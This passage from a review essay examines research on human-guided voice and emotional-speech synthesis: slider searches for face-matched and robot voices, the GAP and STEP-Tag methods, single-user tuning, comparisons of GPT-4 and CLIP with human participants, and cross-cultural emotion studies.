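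The last result is especially relevant to VoiceMe because Lavan and colleagues also found that participants' tendency to answer "same person" varied systematically with the type of image, so they weren't simply guessing. People can evidently have consistent ideas about faces and voices that don't help them identify anyone.

Participants in VoiceMe had less information than people who watch a real video, because the lip movements followed the synthetic voice and did not show how the actor speaks. The study provides evidence of shared expectations about which voices fit which faces. The expectation that women have higher voices than men is right on average, but others may be stereotypes, so Harrison and colleagues' warning against mistaking beliefs for facts applies here too. The expectations may also be local, because the actors were mainly white and all the participants lived in the US.

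### How good were the sliders?

Van Rijn lists seven conditions for a good stimulus space in the thesis. The table applies them to the ten sliders in VoiceMe.

| Condition | Meaning | VoiceMe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Sliders change different features | Components are uncorrelated across speakers, but two of them may still affect the same audible trait |
| Perceptual alignment | Each slider has an intuitive effect | Pilot tests suggested so; the second component strongly affected gender |
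| Smoothness | Small movements cause small changes | Plausible, but the team reports no test |
| Consistency | A slider does the same thing along its whole length | Doubtful, judging by research on other embeddings |
| Completeness | The sliders cover everything relevant | No: 25.4% of the variance, and no control of prosody |
| Efficiency | No slider is irrelevant to the target | Unknown; some may change recording noise |
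| Synthesis | The model responds in real time | VITS is fast, but each voice also needed a lip-synced video |

Van Rijn acknowledges that principal components of speaker embeddings tend to be entangled and incomplete. In *Interpreting the Dimensions of Speaker Embedding Space*, Huckvale analysed other embeddings of 10,000 speakers and found that the principal components captured little of the variance and worked differently for male and female voices. If the same is true of VoiceMe, the sliders would change meaning during a chain that starts with a male voice and ends with a female one.

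Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LISE*, tested whether people can hear what a component stands for. Listeners heard the three speakers who scored highest on a component and the three who scored lowest, then decided which group other speakers belonged to. They were right 59.1% of the time with principal components, where guessing would give 50%, and accuracy exceeded 70% for only four of the 35 components. Accuracy was 83.9% with a different set of components, which can add to a voice but never subtract from it. The task is harder than using a slider because two speakers differ in many ways at once, while a slider changes a single voice in one direction. Even so, VoiceMe could probably have had more intuitive sliders.

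The most favourable evidence comes from Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*. The first component combined pitch and gender, while several later ones each corresponded to one or two traits, such as loudness and speaking rate. Changing a component and resynthesising the speech altered pitch or loudness without affecting unrelated traits, although pitch changed unevenly and jitter did not change systematically. But the features came from WavLM, a general speech model that also represents the words, rather than from a speaker verification network. *Kanade* (2026) reports less clear results for another speech model, in which the first component seemed to control gender and the next two were hard to characterise.

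These studies suggest another reason why gender dominated the results, but they don't settle how well the VoiceMe sliders worked, because none of them examined principal components of SpeakerNet embeddings. Van Rijn attributes gender's dominance to people's vague expectations about which voice goes with a face. But if one slider clearly changes gender and the others have subtler, less predictable effects, participants will easily find the right gender and struggle with the rest, however precise their expectations are. Repeating the experiment with more intuitive sliders could show which explanation is right.

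### Proposed uses

Van Rijn and colleagues propose using the method to create voices for characters in audiobooks and games, for speech assistants, and for people with speech impairments. They didn't test any of these uses, although some of the team later created voices for robots in a similar way. Designers of fictional characters may want a voice that matches the audience's expectations. The team suggests adding sliders for prosody, since the fixed delivery limited how well the voices matched the faces and may have made the speech harder to understand.

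VoiceMe finds the voice that strangers expect from a face, which may not be the voice that a person with a speech impairment would choose for themselves. A within-participant chain, in which the user makes every adjustment, would suit them better. Two sweeps through ten sliders would take only 20 adjustments. The team mentions such chains as an option for future work.

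## Human recordings, robot voices and machine participants (2022 to 2026)

In the studies up to VoiceMe, researchers chose the targets in advance and could test only a few. Most voices were a compromise among many people, and all the participants in the speech experiments lived in the US. Later studies mostly addressed these limits one at a time.

### Emotional speech without emotion words

When participants search for an "angry", "happy" or "sad" voice, the results can't include emotions that the researchers did not name. In *Bridging the prosody GAP*, van Rijn, Lee and Jacoby (2022) therefore used no emotion words and replaced the speech model with human speakers. Their method, Genetic Algorithm with People (GAP), works like a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes altered copies of its best result so far and keeps the best of them.

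Each of the 50 chains started with a synthetic recording of one of ten neutral sentences. Two participants, called creators, listened to the recording and thought of a situation in which someone might speak like that. They then recorded the sentence as if they were in that situation. The instructions avoided words such as "emotion" and "feeling". Seven raters heard the two new recordings and the previous one, and voted for the most emotional. The winning recording went to the next creators, and the chain ended after nine rounds. 28 people acted as creators and 98 as raters.

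Another 131 people rated the emotional strength of the recordings on a four-point scale. The average rose from 1.79 for the synthetic recordings to 2.79 for the last generation, levelling off at around the sixth. This put amateurs using their own microphones in the same range as two collections of acted speech, CREMA-D (2.70) and VENEC (3.11). Part of the rise may come from replacing a synthetic voice with a human one, since the neutral recordings in these collections averaged 2.09.

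The listeners also described each speaker's mood in one word. Random samples of 100 answers contained about 72 different words for GAP, 74 for VENEC and 64 for CREMA-D. Van Rijn and colleagues take this as evidence that GAP covers a wide range of emotions. But listeners also choose many different words when a recording's emotion is unclear, so the count could partly reflect confusion.

Participants using their own voices can make any sound a person can, not just those a few sliders can produce. But the result is a recording rather than a list of settings, so researchers can't apply it to a new sentence, as they did with the 2021 emotional prototypes. They also have to measure it afterwards to find out what makes it emotional. The speaker and the microphone also change along the chain, so differences in prosody mix with differences in voice and sound quality. Some recordings were poor despite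 extensive screening.

GAP may not avoid stereotypes either. The creators didn't know that the experiment was about emotion, but the raters did, and van Rijn and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the most emotional version each time could favour exaggeration. Listeners rated the GAP recordings as slightly less authentic (2.87 out of 4) than those from CREMA-D (3.03) and VENEC (3.21), although amateur equipment may explain some of the difference. Van Rijn adds in his thesis that raters may disagree about what counts as emotional, with some thinking first of positive emotions and others of negative ones.

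### Voices for 175 robots

The next study, *Giving Robots a Voice* (van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues, 2024), used sliders again but with far more targets. Participants created voices for pictures of 175 robots, from industrial machines and drones to humanoids. The whole project involved 2,505 people, all from the UK. Jacoby and André were the paper's last two authors and contributed equally.

Participants had eight sliders. Five changed the speaker's voice in VITS, the TTS model behind VoiceMe, and a sixth changed the speed from 46% to 153% of the original. VITS was trained on human speech and didn't sound like a robot, so the seventh slider selected one of eight audio effects, such as a vocoder that makes the voice monotone and mechanical. The eighth set the strength of the effect. Each iteration passed on the median of five answers, except that the type of effect was chosen by majority vote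 because the effects have no order. In 48 hours, 803 people completed 15 or 16 iterations per robot, about two sweeps through the sliders. A separate group of 142 people found that the voices matched the pictures better as the chains went on, with most of the improvement in the first sweep.

To learn which qualities people notice in robots and their voices without choosing the qualities themselves, the researchers then used a labelling method called STEP-Tag. The first participant sees a picture or hears a voice and types words that describe it. The next participant rates how relevant those words are from one to five, flags any that seem inappropriate, and adds new ones. A word disappears after two flags, though a later participant can bring it back. After ten participants, each robot has a set of labels that several people have checked.

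Participants used 765 different labels for the pictures but only 217 for the voices, which suggests that people find voices harder to describe. Many of the most important labels, such as "friendly" and "humanlike", also appear in earlier research on robots. This overlap is less impressive because the program suggested words as participants typed, including 260 terms from that research.

### Predicting a voice for a new robot

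Tuning a voice takes about 80 answers, so a designer would prefer to reuse an existing voice. The researchers chose 40 attributes, such as "cute" and "mechanical", and had people rate every picture on each one. To predict a voice for a robot, they used the voice of the robot with the most similar ratings.

In a test with 94 raters, the borrowed voices scored slightly lower than the voices tuned for each robot, but the difference was not significant. Both scored much higher than random voices. The researchers repeated the test with 175 pictures from another collection, whose robots had no tuned voices. The borrowed voices again scored much higher than random voices, and about as high as tuned voices paired with the original robots.

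Random settings are a weak baseline, because some are extreme and sound bad with any robot. The second test also included a better comparison, the tuned voice of the least similar robot, and this too scored much lower than the borrowed voice. So a robot's appearance does matter, and participants didn't just settle on one pleasant voice for every robot. How closely a voice needs to match is less clear, because the test did not include the voice of a robot picked at random. The tuned voices themselves averaged only 3.4 out of 5. Van Rijn and colleagues suggest that the model may not be expressive enough, or that people disagree about how a given robot should sound.

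### Gender stereotypes

People rated female-looking robots as younger, cuter, more playful and friendlier, and male-looking ones as more assertive, functional, complex and intelligent. Female voices also seemed young and cute, but not especially friendly. Short training about unconscious bias made almost no difference. The pattern of associations among trained people's picture ratings correlated at .91 with that of untrained people.

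Raters perceived only 13% of the 175 robots as female, but 49% of the tuned voices. Van Rijn and colleagues see this as a sign that the procedure can produce balanced voices from unbalanced pictures. But random voices from the model were already 50% female, so we would also expect an even split if participants paid little attention to gender for most robots. They didn't ignore gender completely, because "feminine" was one of the attributes on which a robot's picture and voice agreed most.

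In the thesis, van Rijn argues that the stereotypes come from the participants, not the data. The associations hardly changed with a second set of robot pictures (a correlation of .85) or with random voices instead of tuned ones (.91). These checks show that the patterns are stable and that tuning didn't create them, but they can't rule out bias in the materials. Both sets of pictures could be biased in the same way, as the 2024 paper notes, and the random voices came from the same speech model as the tuned ones. If that model's female voices tend to sound young, for example, both sets of ratings would link being female with being young.

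### One user instead of a group

The voice a group prefers may not suit any one person, and recruiting hundreds of people is impractical for someone who just wants a voice for their own device. In *VoiceX*, Mertes, Withanage Don and colleagues (2024) presented a tool for a single user. All six authors, including André, worked at Augsburg University. Neither van Rijn nor Jacoby took part, but the tool uses the principal components from the robot study.

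The user first hears a stereotypical male voice and a stereotypical female voice, and picks the one that fits better. The program keeps the chosen voice and makes an alternative, usually by adding small random changes to the chosen voice's ten components. One time in five, the alternative is an entirely new random voice, which helps if the search gets stuck. The user keeps choosing until satisfied. Mertes and colleagues describe this as an evolution strategy, but it is almost the same procedure as Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People, the older method that GSP improved on for colours. The main difference is that VoiceX stops at one good voice instead of collecting samples. Pairwise choices give less information than sliders, but they are easy to make, and the user doesn't need to understand what each component does.

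In the evaluation, each of 65 people tried to create a voice with a particular personality, such as extroverted or emotionally stable. They rated their own success at 4.57 out of 5. They then answered a personality questionnaire about the voice they had made, with less encouraging results:

| Trait | Average score when aiming high | Average score when aiming low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 3.77 | 3.25 |
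| Agreeableness | 3.60 | 3.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.38 | 3.28 |
| Neuroticism | 2.65 | 2.55 |
| Openness | 3.52 | 3.82 |

Only extraversion showed a notable difference in the right direction. With ten tasks and 65 people, each average comes from about six or seven voices, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects. Mertes and colleagues also point out that the questionnaire was designed for people to describe themselves, and that most personality traits may have no recognizable sound. They argue that the user's satisfaction matters most for a personal voice. That is reasonable for a navigation system, but someone who speaks to others through a synthetic voice also needs to know how it sounds to them. The study had no independent listeners rate the voices.

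### Language models as participants

Replacing the participants with an AI model would cut the cost much further. The robot study tested this with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP and the human raters agreed moderately about which robots looked alike (a correlation of .58). But when CLIP rated the robots on the 40 attributes, the associations between attributes were almost uncorrelated with the human ones (.04). CLIP's associations were very consistent from one set of pictures to the other (.87), so a model's consistency is weak evidence that it resembles people.

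Language models can also take part in the sampling itself. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, GPT-4 did a text version of a slider trial, in which it received an incomplete colour code such as "270, 50, unknown" and filled in the number that best suited a word like "strawberry". The resulting colours were far from those in the 2020 human experiment. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, the distance was between .80 and .98, even with the best of four methods for each word.

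These numbers probably underestimate how similar the colours were. The comparison divided colour space into 1,800 small boxes, but the human chains supplied only about 150 colours per word, so two sets of similar reds could fall into different boxes. The human colours were also averages over several people, which made their distribution artificially narrow.

*Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs* (Huang, van Rijn and colleagues, 2024) made a more direct comparison, though with written sentences rather than speech. One participant named the tone of a sentence, such as "grateful". A second, who saw only that word, wrote a new sentence in that tone, and a third named the tone of the new sentence. If T is the tone and S the sentence, the participants alternately draw from p(T|S) and p(S|T). This is Gibbs sampling with two variables, and it needs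 neither sliders nor a fixed list of tones. The researchers ran the procedure with 955 people in the UK and separately with GPT-4.

GPT-4 used a much narrower range of tones than people did. Its most common tone, "excited", made up 25% of its answers, while people's most common tone, "grateful", made up only 4% of theirs. The variety in GPT-4's answers was equivalent to using about nine tones equally often, compared with about 45 for people. Some of that gap may be due to comparing one model with hundreds of individuals, each with their own vocabulary.

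People and GPT-4 then rated the same 80 sentences for 40 tones. They largely agreed about which tones resemble each other (a correlation of .81), mainly because both separated pleasant tones from unpleasant ones. Agreement about individual tones varied a lot, with ratings correlating at .89 for "joyful", .46 for "apologetic" and .30 for "proud". A researcher who used GPT-4 in place of people would therefore get good data for some tones and poor data for others, and couldn't tell which without asking people as well. Huang and colleagues tested a single 2023 version of GPT-4 and didn't vary its settings or the wording of the instructions. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are out of date.

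Van Rijn concludes in the thesis that models are useful for trying out an experiment and preparing the analysis, but are at most a proxy for human behaviour. Even if a model matched today's listeners well, researchers would still need to test people to find out whether its answers were right for a new group or a new kind of sound. Jacoby has also worked on groups that include both people and AI. Princeton University (2026) lists Jacoby as last author of a conference paper, *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*.

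### Do cultures share emotional voices?

Whether the prototypes would suit listeners elsewhere depends on how far cultures agree about emotional speech. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023), in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions to speech*, studied this with existing recordings. They gathered more than 3,000 minutes of speech by 432 people from around the world who had tried to express six emotions or to sound neutral. Seven acoustic factors, such as loudness, summarised each recording. For each emotion e, a statistical model then calculated a score:

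score(e) = a(e) + Σₖ [gₖ(e) + dₖ(e)]·xₖ

Here xₖ is the recording's value on factor k, a(e) accounts for how common the emotion is in the data, and gₖ(e) is a weight that applies to everyone. The last term, dₖ(e), adjusts that weight for a particular group or speaker. If loudness signals anger everywhere but less strongly in one country, g is positive and d is negative for that country. The model predicts the emotion with the highest score.

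Models that adjusted for country, language, sex and individual speakers did better than a model with only the shared weights, and the adjustments contributed more to the predictions than the shared weights did. A model that adjusted for the collection each recording came from did better than one that adjusted for country and language. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri note that a collection often draws its speakers from one city or institution, so adjusting for it can capture finer social differences. But collections probably also differ in their instructions and recording conditions, which may explain some of the apparent cultural variation.

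*The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, a review of nearly three decades of research, reached a compatible result, finding no consensus on how specific emotions sound. Yet research cited in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) found that listeners recognize emotions in foreign languages more often than they would by chance. These findings can both be true, because a Japanese listener might recognize the American "sad" voice as sad and still choose a different one if given the sliders.

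Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti (2026) tested a similar method in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*. Ten Chinese, ten Indonesian and ten Japanese listeners each tuned a TTS model trained on American English to produce seven kinds of delivery, including angry, sad and sleepy. The model had only two settings, for how energetic and how pleasant the speech should sound. In each round, listeners selected the versions that best fit the emotion, and a genetic algorithm mixed and slightly altered the settings of those versions. Most searches took no more than three rounds.

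In blind comparisons, 15 of these listeners preferred their own settings to the averages from the American recordings 76% of the time. That alone is not evidence of a cultural difference, because no Americans took part, and Americans might also have preferred settings they had tuned themselves. In a more informative comparison, listeners from each country chose between the average settings of the three groups and picked their own group's 65% to 70% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call these results preliminary, and ten people are too few to represent a country.

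In his thesis, van Rijn outlines a much larger project. It would begin by collecting emotional speech in English and German with GAP and labelling it with STEP-Tag. People in both countries would label some of the same recordings, so their words could be compared through the sounds they describe. The German "Wut", for example, should be close to "anger". The next stage would extend this to nine languages, including Vietnamese, Greek and Mandarin, and the last stage to many more countries. Van Rijn also proposes a GSP experiment with a multilingual TTS model, in which participants would match speech to emotionally evocative pictures, since an emotion word may have no exact translation.

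The methods may not work equally well in every culture. Van Rijn notes that imitating a stranger's voice could seem rude in some cultures, and that some languages may have no word for "emotion". Online participants also tend to be better educated and more exposed to Western ideas than others in their country, which would make cultures look more alike than they are. Jacoby has since continued this work with music. The publications listed on Jacoby's University of Cambridge page include *GlobalMood* (2025), a cross-cultural benchmark for recognizing emotion in music.

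### Emotion control in current speech systems

Speech technology has meanwhile moved away from settings that a person adjusts by hand. In *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose SASLM, a model that writes a reply to the user and uses its own internal state to determine how the reply should sound, without an emotion label or written instruction. During training, it produces several spoken versions, scores them for emotion, prosody and naturalness, and learns to favour the better ones. SASLM achieved the best results among open-source systems on a test of empathetic conversation.

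This is far more convenient than a slider search, but in that stage of training the model scores its own speech, so what it scores as sympathetic could drift away from what listeners find sympathetic. People usually rate the speech at the end. For *Sympatheia* (2026), a voice assistant with continuous control over emotion, 20 US participants heard answers from seven systems and rated how well each suited the user's emotional state. Such ratings can show which system people like best, but not whether they would have preferred a voice that none of the seven produced. A slider search can find such a voice if the model can produce it.

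Written instructions also require the right words, and the robot study suggests that people have few words for voices. Sliders avoid this problem, and the two approaches could work well together. An instruction such as "sad but composed" would produce a starting voice, which people could refine with a few slider adjustments. Starting close to the target would remove the need for many of the answers GSP now uses in its first sweep, but researchers who want to study listeners would still need varied starting points so that the model's initial output doesn't determine the result.
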